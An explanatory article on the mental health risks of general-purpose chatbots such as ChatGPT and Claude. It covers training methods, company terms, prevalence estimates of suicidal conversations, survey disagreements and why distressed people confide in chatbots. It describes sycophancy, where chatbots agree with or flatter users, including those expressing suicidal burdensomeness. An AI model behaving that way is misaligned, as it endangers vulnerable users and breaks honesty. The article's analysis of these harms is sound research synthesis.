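# Harms from using general-purpose chatbots for depression, self-harm, eating disorders and substance use

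## General-purpose chatbots and the job they were built for

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language on almost any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People use them for recipes, homework, tax questions and computer code, and many also tell them about depression, thoughts of suicide, eating disorders and drug use. The makers did not build or test these systems as treatment for such problems. The concern is that a chatbot may give a person in trouble dangerous information, agree where a friend would object, or provide so much comfort that the person stops looking for help elsewhere.

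People confided in computer programs long before today's chatbots existed. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) recounts that users found ELIZA comforting, although the program, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, did little more than turn their keywords into questions. The habit is now common enough that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does investigations for Congress, published a short briefing on it, "AI Chatbots and Mental Health," in November 2026. According to this *Science & Tech Spotlight*, nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

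### The conditions

Clinical depression is low mood or loss of interest that lasts at least two weeks, along with other symptoms, such as poor sleep, exhaustion or trouble concentrating, that interfere with ordinary life. Surveys often measure it with the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight questions about the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more out of 24 usually counts as probable depression. The PHQ-8 omits the last question of the PHQ-9, which covers thoughts of death and self-harm, so researchers who use the PHQ-8 alone cannot identify which participants were suicidal.

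Suicidal ideation means thoughts of death or suicide. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when they think of killing themselves. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. An eating disorder is a lasting disturbance in eating, or in efforts to control weight, that damages health or daily life. The main ones are anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa and binge-eating disorder. A substance use disorder is a pattern of using alcohol or another drug that a person cannot control despite the harm it does.

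### How the systems work

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which developers train in stages, starting with an enormous quantity of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After enough training, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including text nobody would want continued. A large crawl of the web will include both psychiatric textbooks and forums where people encourage each other's eating disorders, and training on prediction alone does not favor the textbooks.

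So developers bring in human raters, who compare replies to the same message and mark the better one. A common method is then to train a second model to predict the ratings, and to adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. This training accounts for most of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use, but because people tend to like replies that agree with them, it also pushes the chatbot towards agreement. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not is called sycophancy. GAO warns that there is no universal way to turn it off. Users can change their settings or how they phrase requests, and companies can change the standing instructions that precede each conversation or the reward signals in training, but each of these only reduces the tendency. Flattery about a mediocre business plan is a nuisance, but agreeing with a user who has just written that their family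 would be better off without them is much worse.

Safety training uses much the same methods to teach the model to decline harmful requests and respond carefully to people at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. Staff write detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, while clinicians write ideal replies to messages about mental health and rate the replies that models produce. The clinicians' agreement on whether a given reply was acceptable ranged from 71 to 77 per cent, which OpenAI calls fair. Some of what safety training aims for is therefore a matter of professional opinion.

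Two other features, the context window and cross-chat memory, determine how much of what a person has said can inform a reply. A language model doesn't retain anything between messages on its own, so for each reply the software gives it the conversation so far and the company's instructions. The context window is the most text the model can process at once. In a very long conversation, the software may drop or summarize early messages, and something the user disclosed in them may be lost. With cross-chat memory, the product stores notes or extracts from earlier conversations and inserts them into new ones. Two people who type the same sentence can therefore get different replies if one of them mentioned a hospital stay in an earlier conversation.

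A crisis referral points the user to a helpline, an emergency service or a professional, but the user has to make contact. The model may write the referral into its reply, or other software may add it. In its protocol for suicide and self-harm, Anthropic describes automated systems that look for signs of suicidal thoughts and trigger a banner listing crisis services in the user's region. The banner can also appear when a user is worried about somebody else or is writing fiction centered on suicide. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, ChatGPT provides local crisis resources, encourages users to contact professionals or trusted people, and directs them to seek emergency help in the most serious cases.

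### Companions and purpose-built chatbots

Journalists often, and researchers sometimes, confuse general-purpose chatbots with two other kinds of product. Companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters. Purpose-built mental health chatbots are designed to support or treat people with mental health problems, for instance by teaching breathing exercises or helping them between appointments. Their developers say they train these systems on mental health data and therapeutic techniques, and a few have tested them in randomised trials.

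GAO reports that, as of November 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care, including those built for that purpose. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation that allows faster review, but the designation does not guarantee authorisation. Experts cited by GAO think it is too early to substitute any chatbot for professional care. They also caution that talk of "therapeutic approaches" can lead users to believe they are getting care comparable to a clinician's.

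These categories describe how companies design and sell their products, but people also use them for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) has a section on general-purpose chatbots used as companions. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei (2025) testified to Congress that general-purpose chatbots were not mainly intended for emotional support, yet many people use them for coaching, therapy and even romance. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* describes them as good at looking up information and helping with writing, but not clinically validated for mental health advice. Some have presented themselves to users as licensed nurses or therapists.

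### What the makers say their chatbots are for

In their legal documents, the companies say fairly consistently that their chatbots are not a substitute for professional help. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), customers agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a substitute for professional advice" and to use it at their sole risk. OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of 100 dollars or what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic writes that Claude is "not designed as a therapist" and that it does not intend Claude to diagnose or treat any medical condition. OpenAI accepts users from 13, with a parent's permission until 18, while Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be adults.

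The same companies also describe their chatbots as a source of emotional support. In October 2025, announcing changes to how ChatGPT handles distress, OpenAI wrote that the chatbot "can provide a supportive space for people to process what they’re feeling", and can guide them towards friends, family or a professional when appropriate. Anthropic designs Claude to "remain supportive when users express distress". It cites evidence from crisis intervention that reducing isolation, steadying emotions and making sure people feel heard all help to stabilise someone. Those are a crisis counsellor's aims, and Anthropic states in the same document that Claude is no substitute for clinical care.

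The two can be reconciled, since a good friend can also offer a supportive space without practising medicine. In a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, wrote that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand legal and health information.

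Psychotherapy consists largely of talk. When a chatbot asks a depressed user how long they have felt this way, and then suggests checking a bleak thought against the evidence, the exchange resembles a therapy session. Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at RAND who studies how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told reporters in a story carried by TribLive that it is ambiguous whether chatbots provide "treatment or advice or companionship". He added that a conversation can start out harmless and then change. A disclaimer the user accepted at sign-up does not settle which of the three they are getting in a given conversation.

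The companies' usage policies are mostly lists of things customers may not do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective since 20 November 2026, prohibit using its services to promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, with extra rules for minors against graphic self-harm content and the promotion of unhealthy dieting. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has similar bans and explicitly prohibits soliciting methods of suicide or self-harm. Users who tell a chatbot that they want to die break neither company's rules, but they might well break them by asking how to do it, and would then be violating the terms of service while in acute danger.

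The rules on professional advice come closer to the question of purpose, and OpenAI's have shifted. The earlier wording, as Bloomberg Government quotes it, barred users from obtaining "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement, and gave medical advice as an example. Taken literally, that covered anyone who asked ChatGPT what to do about their own antidepressants. OpenAI now directs the rule at people "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. A start-up that sells an unsupervised therapy bot on top of OpenAI's models falls under it; on a plain reading, a person asking on their own behalf does not. Anthropic classes assessing, diagnosing or treating a mental health condition as a high-risk use, and requires a qualified person to review such a recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it. That makes sense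 for a clinic or an app developer. It is hard to see how it would work for somebody alone with Claude at midnight. (Whether terms like these would protect a company in court is a separate matter, which Bloomberg Government treats as open.)

American regulators decide whether a product is a medical device largely by its intended use, and they look to the maker's own claims for evidence of that use. A company that announces a treatment for depression can expect a demand for trials, but a company mostly avoids this if it offers a general assistant that it also describes as a supportive space. General-purpose chatbots could therefore become widely used for mental health support before anyone had to show how they affect users.

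### The research on harm so far

Researchers have been trying to catch up. The broadest map of their work comes from Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. A scoping review charts what a field has studied, without pooling the results into one estimate. The team searched five databases in September 2025, added a further search that November, and kept 119 of the 3,137 articles they found. They sorted the harms into five groups:

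- direct psychiatric and psychological harm, such as the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts or delusions;
- harm to behaviour and relationships, such as emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people;
- harm to thinking and learning, when people hand over mental work they used to do themselves;
- safety failures in the chatbot's output, including false information, bias and sycophancy;
- problems of governance and privacy, such as weak protection for what users disclose.

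Unlike the other groups, the last two cover causes or risks of harm. The review counts a leaked confession or a sycophantic reply whether or not anyone was harmed.

About a third of the 119 articles (40) are conceptual and contain no data. Thirty-two of these are general essays, editorials and narrative reviews about what might go wrong. The team filed the other eight under more specific topics: six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis", meaning delusions that people link to chatbot use, and two of the 36 on dependence. Of the 32 general pieces, 13 raise data security, 12 raise false information and 12 raise bias, while only nine discuss the danger to people with suicidal thoughts or severe illness.

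Diel and colleagues' review includes 29 articles on the use of chatbots for mental health support, 18 of which gave chatbots invented messages or case descriptions and judged the replies. These tests can show that a bad reply is possible, but they usually begin with an empty chat, whereas a real user may bring months of history and stored memories. They also do not follow anyone to see what effect the replies had. Only two of the 29 articles examined patients' own exchanges with a chatbot, and the team found no research on whether inappropriate replies change users' mental health. The harm with the best experimental support in the review is that people who delegate a mental task to a chatbot tend to do worse on later tasks of that kind.

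Some reviews of clinical trials of chatbots are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about how safe it is to use a general-purpose chatbot alone. Diel and colleagues explain that the trials typically involve specialised chatbots, extra safeguards or supervision by clinicians, while the worst reported outcomes come from people using general-purpose chatbots by themselves.

The review left out articles mainly about benefits, so its total doesn't show the balance of good and harm, and it warns against concluding that chatbots are mostly harmful. It included preprints and did not grade the quality of any study. The three people who selected the articles agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), mostly because they differed over how much an article had to focus on harm to qualify. The searches ended in November 2025, and companies have replaced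 their models several times since.

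## How many people have these conversations

Only the chatbot companies have the records needed to count these conversations directly. Everyone else has to ask people whether they have had one. Estimates range from a fraction of one per cent to well over half, largely because the percentages have different denominators.

### Suicidal conversations in ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT handles distress and estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

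OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. The first estimate did not include implicit signs or suicidal thoughts without plans. The second figure is still smaller because it is a share of messages rather than users, and someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan may also send it two hundred messages about work in the same week. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Adding these shares would count some people twice, because one user can show several kinds of sign.

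The share of users who have such a conversation over a year is higher than the weekly share, but OpenAI's post has no data to show by how much. It would still be 0.15 per cent if the same 1.2 million people came back every week, and 52 times as high, or 7.8 per cent, if the group were completely different each week.

No one outside OpenAI knows whether the weekly rate has stayed the same. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. At the old rate, 1.8 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, but newer users may differ from earlier ones in age, country or what they want from a chatbot. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

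Suicidal thoughts are common. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 20.4 per cent of high-school students had considered attempting suicide. As OpenAI points out, any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them. A large number of suicidal users is therefore not in itself a sign that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. OpenAI's estimate is more useful as a measure of roughly how many people each week are in a state where a bad reply could matter a great deal.

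The post has no figures for eating disorders, alcohol or drug use, or depression without suicidal signs. OpenAI chose to start with psychosis and mania, reasoning that its work on suicide already addressed the most acute depression. So a user who writes every night for months about feeling worthless, but never hints at death, may not appear in any of these counts.

### Why rare events are hard to count

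People can't read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies have to use software to flag the worrying ones. Even very good software produces many false alarms when the conversations it is meant to detect are rare.

Among a million users, a rate of 0.15 per cent would mean that 1,500 are truly at risk. A hypothetical detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 999 wrongly. Only about 57 per cent of the 2,349 people flagged would be at risk, even though the detector wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 people who are not. Its recall (the share of real cases it catches) would be 90 per cent, and its precision (the share of its flags that are real cases) would be about 57 per cent.

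The false alarms also distort the estimate of how common the problem is. This detector flags 0.23 per cent of users, when the true figure is 0.15 per cent. An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, the formula recovers the 0.15 per cent. But the correction is accurate only if the analyst knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If that rate were really 0.2 per cent, the same 2,349 flags would imply a true share of about 0.04 per cent, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would have inflated the estimate almost fourfold.

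OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It does not give the detector's error rates in the post, or say whether the 0.15 per cent allows for them. The detector will also miss suicidal people who ask only about homework. The figure of 1.2 million is probably best taken as a rough indication of scale.

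### Emotional support as a share of conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic have also studied how often people use their chatbots for emotional matters in general, not only suicidal planning, and the shares are again small. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, which found that 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection. A 2025 Anthropic study classed 131,484 of 4.5 million Claude conversations, or 2.9 per cent, as "affective", according to *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026). That category included coaching and advice about other people as well as counselling and companionship.

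A newer Anthropic analysis, by Bernaerts and colleagues, covers a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6 per cent of them, the user sought personal guidance, meaning help deciding what to do next. Personal guidance is a different category from emotional use, so this figure does not show that emotional use doubled in a year. Health and wellness accounted for 27.2 per cent of the guidance conversations and relationships for 12.3 per cent, or about 1.6 and 0.7 per cent of all conversations.

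These figures seem to conflict with a widely read 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, which named mental health support as the most common use of AI. Bodner and colleagues asked its author about the method, which involved collecting examples of AI use from Reddit forums. People are presumably more likely to post about a chatbot helping them through a breakup than about one fixing a spreadsheet formula, so the companies' own counts are much better evidence of what people use AI for most.

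A small share of conversations can involve a large share of people. If every user had fifty conversations a month with a chatbot and one of them was about a panic attack, emotional conversations would make up only 2 per cent of the total, but every user would have had one. To find out how many people turn to a chatbot when they are struggling, researchers need to count people rather than conversations, and those outside the companies need surveys to do that.

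### What people report in surveys

The strongest evidence on young Americans comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). It used a standing panel of households that the research organisation RAND recruits at random from postal addresses. In England, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) analysed the OxWell survey, which pupils, mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, fill in anonymously during the school day.

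Surveys of American adults differ in whom they sampled. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, weighted its poll to represent the whole adult population. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, recruited people aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel. Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues surveyed only people who already used generative AI. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported their finding that nearly a third of these users, and almost half of those in severe distress, used AI for this purpose. The preprint *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* gives more precise figures that match these.

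Two polls produced higher numbers. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports one, and Euronews (2026) reports the other, by the insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos.

| Survey | People asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Ever asking a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
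| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 pupils in England, mostly aged 11 to 18, February to May 2025 | Getting mental health support from an AI platform in the past year | 2.7% |
| KFF | 1,343 American adults, February and March 2026 | Using AI for mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |
| Ueda | 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, October 2025 | Using AI for mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
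| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | 584 adult users of generative AI | Turning to it for emotional support or coping advice | 29.3% |
| Mental Health UK | 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over, October and November 2025 | Using chatbots for mental health support | 37% |
| Euronews (AXA and Ipsos) | 19,000 adults in 18 countries, January and February 2026 | Seeking mental health advice through AI | Over 60% |

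Use among young people seems to be rising quickly. The RAND team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, found 13.1 per cent among the same age group. McBain and colleagues date that survey to 2024 and say the rise took a year, but according to the earlier paper the team collected its answers in February and March 2025, so the gap was about nine months. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a six-point difference between two samples of about 1,000 people. Some of it may come from differences between the surveys, since the earlier one asked about feeling "sad, angry, or nervous" and also drew on a second panel, while the later one, as the later paper describes it, added "stressed" to the question.

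Use also rises with age through the teens. In the November 2025 survey, McBain and colleagues found that it reached 24.1 per cent among those aged 18 to 21.

Most of this use involves general-purpose chatbots. In the Mental Health UK poll, 66 per cent of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health had used a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI, and 29 per cent had used one built for mental health. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited 276 Belgians who talked to chatbots about their mental health, of whom 239 used ChatGPT, seven used Replika and two used Character.AI. However, surveys that ask about "AI chatbots" include some users of companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which McBain's team named among its examples.

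### Why the surveys disagree

In December 2025, George Mason University and the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, ran polls within about a week of each other. Bodner and colleagues list both samples as nationally representative. George Mason found that 53.6 per cent used AI to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, while the Bipartisan Policy Center found that 15 per cent used it for help with mental health or wellbeing. Behaviour can't have changed that much in a week, so the difference must come mostly from how the pollsters asked, whom they asked, or which respondents they counted.

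The estimates differ partly because they are shares of different groups. Hadar Shoval's 29.3 per cent is a share of people who use generative AI, while KFF's 16 per cent is a share of all adults. If half of all adults used generative AI, 29.3 per cent of users would be about 15 per cent of adults, close to KFF's figure.

Denominators also tend to get lost when one paper cites another. In February 2025, Rousmaniere and colleagues surveyed 499 American adults with a mental health condition. Bodner and colleagues report that 49 per cent of the participants who used large language models did so for mental health support, whereas Bernaerts and colleagues give nearly 49 per cent as a share of all participants. Either way, the figure describes people who already had a condition, so it is not an estimate for users in general.

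Bodner and colleagues also combine figures that measure different things. They write that published estimates run from 3 to 70 per cent of AI users, but their source for the low end appears to be Anthropic's study, which counted conversations. Their own table includes a figure above that range, from a web survey in India which reported that 88 per cent of students turned to AI in times of stress. Their pooled estimate, about 27 per cent of AI users, combines shares of users with shares of whole populations, including KFF's. They acknowledge that an exact estimate is impossible, and the pooled figure shows little more than that the behaviour is common.

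The period a survey asks about matters just as much. Someone who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam counts as having "ever" used it for mental health advice, and so does someone who confides in it every night. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 19.2 per cent of young people had ever asked for such advice. Combined with users' answers about how often they asked, this implies that about 8 per cent of all young people asked at least monthly, 3 per cent at least weekly, and 1 per cent daily or almost daily. In the study by Bernaerts and colleagues, 73 of the 181 Belgian applied psychology students who agreed to take part had some experience of using a chatbot for their mental health, but only seven did so weekly and none did so daily.

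The wording of the question is probably the main reason the English figure is so low. The OxWell survey asked pupils where they had got mental health support in the past year, and listed AI platforms among options ranging from information websites to specialist services. Okechukwu and colleagues point out that many other surveys ask what people use AI for, and that their own approach may give a more conservative estimate. A pupil who complains to ChatGPT about a friend might well say yes when asked about getting advice when upset, but not think of it as support comparable to seeing a counsellor.

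Another British survey, by the charity Internet Matters, suggests how much this matters. It questioned 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2025, when OxWell was also under way. In the summary by Bodner and colleagues, 23 per cent used chatbots to seek advice, 16 per cent because they wanted a friend, and 3 per cent for emotional help or therapy. The last figure is close to OxWell's 2.7 per cent.

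The English pupils, whose mean age was 14, were also younger on average than the Americans, but age can explain only part of the gap. Among the 12- to 14-year-olds in the American survey, 23 of 229 (about 10 per cent) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

Finally, people who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. A little over half of American adults are under 50, so even if nobody older had used AI for their mental health, KFF's result would mean that at most about 31 per cent of under-50s had done so in a year. Yet 35 per cent of Ueda's respondents, surveyed four months earlier, said they did so in a typical week. As precautions, Ueda left AI out of the invitation and used quotas to match the sample to the population by sex, age, race and ethnicity. But quotas cannot correct for everything that makes members of an online panel unusual, and about 70 per cent of this sample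 had seen a mental health professional at some point. Ueda warns against treating the paper's percentages as national estimates, and KFF's figure is the better guide to American adults.

Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that 30 to 50 per cent of responses to such online surveys may come from bots. They found that estimates averaged 19 per cent in the five polls that verified respondents' identities, against 35.8 per cent in the other 14. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the five verified polls range from 5 per cent, among American university students in 2024, to 47 per cent, in a sample of 107 members of the public.

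The more careful surveys also have gaps. In the American youth survey, 58.4 per cent of those invited took part. In OxWell, schools chose whether to join, and a quarter of the pupils who agreed to take part never reached the question about AI. Heavy chatbot users could be over- or under-represented among those who did not answer, and there is no way to tell from the answers of those who did.

### Distress and chatbot use

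The surveys agree much better on who uses chatbots this way. People with more symptoms do so more often. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, the share was 29.3 per cent among all users and 47.0 per cent among those in severe distress. Other teams report the link as an adjusted odds ratio, which compares the odds of use in two groups after allowing for differences such as age and sex. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Ueda found a ratio of 1.71 for weekly use among people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. Among English pupils, Okechukwu and colleagues found ratios of 1.39 for those who had ever self-harmed and 1.58 for those who were often lonely.

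In Ueda's survey, 5.5 per cent of respondents were heavy users, meaning they used AI for mental health concerns every day, or for long sessions on several days a week. People who had thought about killing themselves at least "sometimes" in the past year had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 3.95). If 4 in 100 people without such thoughts were heavy users, about 9 in 100 otherwise similar people with such thoughts would be. The link is substantial, but on these numbers most people with suicidal thoughts would not be heavy users.

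Chatbot use and depression could be linked because unhappy people have more reason to look for support, because long hours with a chatbot might deepen someone's unhappiness, or both. A third factor could also produce the link. For example, someone with no one to talk to may become depressed and, separately, start talking to a chatbot. Adjusting for such factors helps if the researchers have measured the right ones, but it cannot establish whether the depression or the chatbot use came first.

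People answered each of these surveys only once, so the results cannot show whether someone's symptoms began before or after their chatbot use. Ueda asked about suicidal thoughts over the past year and chatbot use in a typical week. The English pupils reported whether they had ever self-harmed and whether they had used AI for support in the past year. Some of that self-harm probably happened before the pupils first used ChatGPT, which would fit the idea that troubled pupils seek out chatbots, but the survey did not collect dates.

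Part of the correlation also comes from what the surveys asked. Researchers asked about using AI for mental health concerns, and people with few such concerns have little reason to do so. A survey of who visits therapists would show much the same pattern. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice, but few people would conclude that talking to the physician caused the chatbot use.

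## What people in distress say about why they use a chatbot and how it goes

The most common explanation for why people take these problems to general-purpose chatbots is that they can't get proper care. The link between seeing a physician and asking a chatbot doesn't fit this explanation well. A second explanation is that people are afraid to tell someone who might worry, judge them or call the police. If lack of care is the main reason, people who have a therapist should be less likely to use chatbots this way, but having a therapist may make little difference if the main reason is fear of how a listener would react.

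### When care is out of reach

Many people with serious problems go without treatment. According to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*, 40 per cent of American adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that nearly half of adults with a mental illness got no treatment in 2024.

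The best evidence that people use chatbots because they are easy to access comes from a survey of people who had just lost a mental health app. In January 2026 Slingshot AI withdrew Ash, its purpose-built chatbot, from the UK because of uncertainty about how regulators would classify it. Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, asked 393 former users where they had turned since. General-purpose AI had become the main source of support for 27 per cent, a private therapist for 8 per cent and the National Health Service for 5 per cent, while 26 per cent had not sought any support. Among the 157 who used general-purpose AI for their mental health, 78 per cent gave instant access as a reason, 74 per cent gave cost, and 18 per cent said it felt more helpful than the alternatives.

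Only 5.3 per cent of the people invited took part, and most of the authors worked for Slingshot, which had an interest in showing that the withdrawal left people worse off. Ash had been free, so its former users may care more than most about price. The list of reasons that people could tick did not include a wish to avoid burdening others.

A survey at a university hospital's psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, points the other way. Over six months, Diel and colleagues asked new patients whether they had ever consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30 per cent) had. The share was 27 per cent among patients who had never had psychotherapy, 30 per cent among those who had had it in the past and 32 per cent among those currently in it. (The article swaps the labels for users and non-users in two of these groups, but only this reading fits its total.)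 Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Because the clinic asked patients as they arrived, without advertising for chatbot users, the sample is less skewed towards such users than most. But everyone in it had managed to get an appointment, so it is little guide to people who can't get one.

The Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues also found that many users had experience of treatment. Of the members of the public who answered the question, 42 per cent were in psychological treatment and another 40 per cent had been in the past. The team recruited them through social media, lectures and notices at the end of newspaper and magazine articles, which probably attracted people interested in the subject.

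Access matters to people in treatment too, who often lack someone to talk to between appointments. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis, in most cases to ChatGPT. Of these, 32 per cent said they had no access to a professional or a peer at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. Constant availability was also the most common reason for using a chatbot in the Belgian survey, chosen by 70 per cent of the public sample, while 33 per cent chose price.

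In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 81 per cent of participants who were not in care agreed that AI substituted for some support they would otherwise seek, compared with 56 per cent of those in care. About 16 per cent of all participants said AI was the only support they used for their mental health. Seventy per cent of this small group, some 33 people, were not in care, and 70 per cent had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

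### The cost of telling someone

Varadarajan's team studied why people with serious mental health problems turn to AI. They began by collecting 3.3 million Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in communities about mental health and AI. They used software to compare the sentences in each post with sample sentences about using AI and about severe distress, and kept the 2,008 posts that resembled both. From 230 of these, they built a framework of eight broad categories and 27 narrower codes, covering topics from the circumstances that lead someone to a chatbot to what the person wishes it had done.

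Three of the researchers then independently coded the same 100 posts. Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 for the broad categories and 0.48 for the narrow codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two careful readers would often have coded the same passage differently, so the framework is a poor basis for counting. The team instead used it to write the questions for a survey.

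The survey reached 202 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the past 12 months, all of them had used an AI chatbot for emotional support and had at least one of the following: suicidal thoughts, self-injury, emergency or inpatient care, or symptoms or treatment of a diagnosed mental health condition. Just over half (51.5 per cent) had wished to be dead or thought of killing themselves, and 21 people had stayed in a psychiatric hospital or unit. Most (71 per cent) were currently in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The survey covered companion chatbots as well as ChatGPT and its rivals, and the team did not separate the results by product.

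The most common reason participants gave was that they "did not want to burden or worry another person" (62 per cent), followed by worry about being judged or misunderstood (53 per cent). Fewer said they had wanted professional help but couldn't afford it (31 per cent) or couldn't get it soon enough (29 per cent). Forty per cent had no one they trusted to talk to, so many of those who feared being a burden did have someone they could have told. One participant, who was in therapy, used AI to get through panic attacks because they didn't want to burden anyone.

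Telling a professional can also have bad consequences, and about 21 per cent of participants were afraid of what might happen if they did. One participant had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and nobody else to look after him if the participant was admitted to hospital. Another 28 per cent thought their problem was not serious enough for professional help.

The team also asked participants for their single most important reason. Interpersonal reasons came first for 49 per cent and barriers to care for 19 per cent, but the list offered four interpersonal reasons and only two barriers. The average per option was about 12 per cent for interpersonal reasons and 9 per cent for barriers. One of the four interpersonal reasons, that no trusted person was available at that moment, could just as well count as a problem of access. The comparison between burden and affordability, 62 per cent against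 31, avoids the problem of unequal numbers of options because each is a single option. However, most participants already had care, so they had less reason to say they couldn't get it.

The reasons a survey leaves off its list matter even more. Bernaerts and colleagues did not list not wanting to burden others as an option, and only five of their 276 members of the public wrote in that they didn't want to bother anyone. Ajmani and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people explain in their own words, and the two explanations were about equally common.

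| Study | How people gave reasons | Availability and price | Cost of telling a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues | List that included burden | Unaffordable 31%; not available soon enough 29% | Burden 62%; judgement 53% |
| Bernaerts and colleagues (public sample) | List without burden, plus free text | Always available 70%; free or cheaper 33% | Easier than a real person 38%; anonymity 26% |
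| Stamatis and colleagues | List without burden or judgement | Instant access 78%; cost 74% | More private, or easier than human support: both less common than cost |
| Ajmani and colleagues | Own words | No one accessible at the time 32% | Judgement 33%; burden 26% |

Each explanation therefore applies to many people, and the same person can easily have both reasons. For people already in treatment, the drawbacks of telling someone explain more of their chatbot use, since they use chatbots about as often as other patients do. These studies can't show which reason matters more across the population, because each sampled people who already used chatbots or had already reached a clinic.

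In the Belgian public sample, 71 of the 111 people in treatment had not told their therapist about their conversations with a chatbot. Some may have expected disapproval, and others may not have thought it worth mentioning.

### Burdensomeness and suicide

Wanting to spare other people is particularly significant in research on suicide. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005 and Kimberly Van Orden and colleagues developed in 2010, the desire to die comes from thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness. *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide and Relationship Satisfaction* defines the first as loneliness and isolation, and the second as a person's belief that they are a burden on others or that others would be better off without them. The theory separates wanting to die from being able to act on it. *First- and Second-Generation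 Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* explains that people acquire this ability through repeated painful or frightening experiences, which wear down the fear of pain and death.

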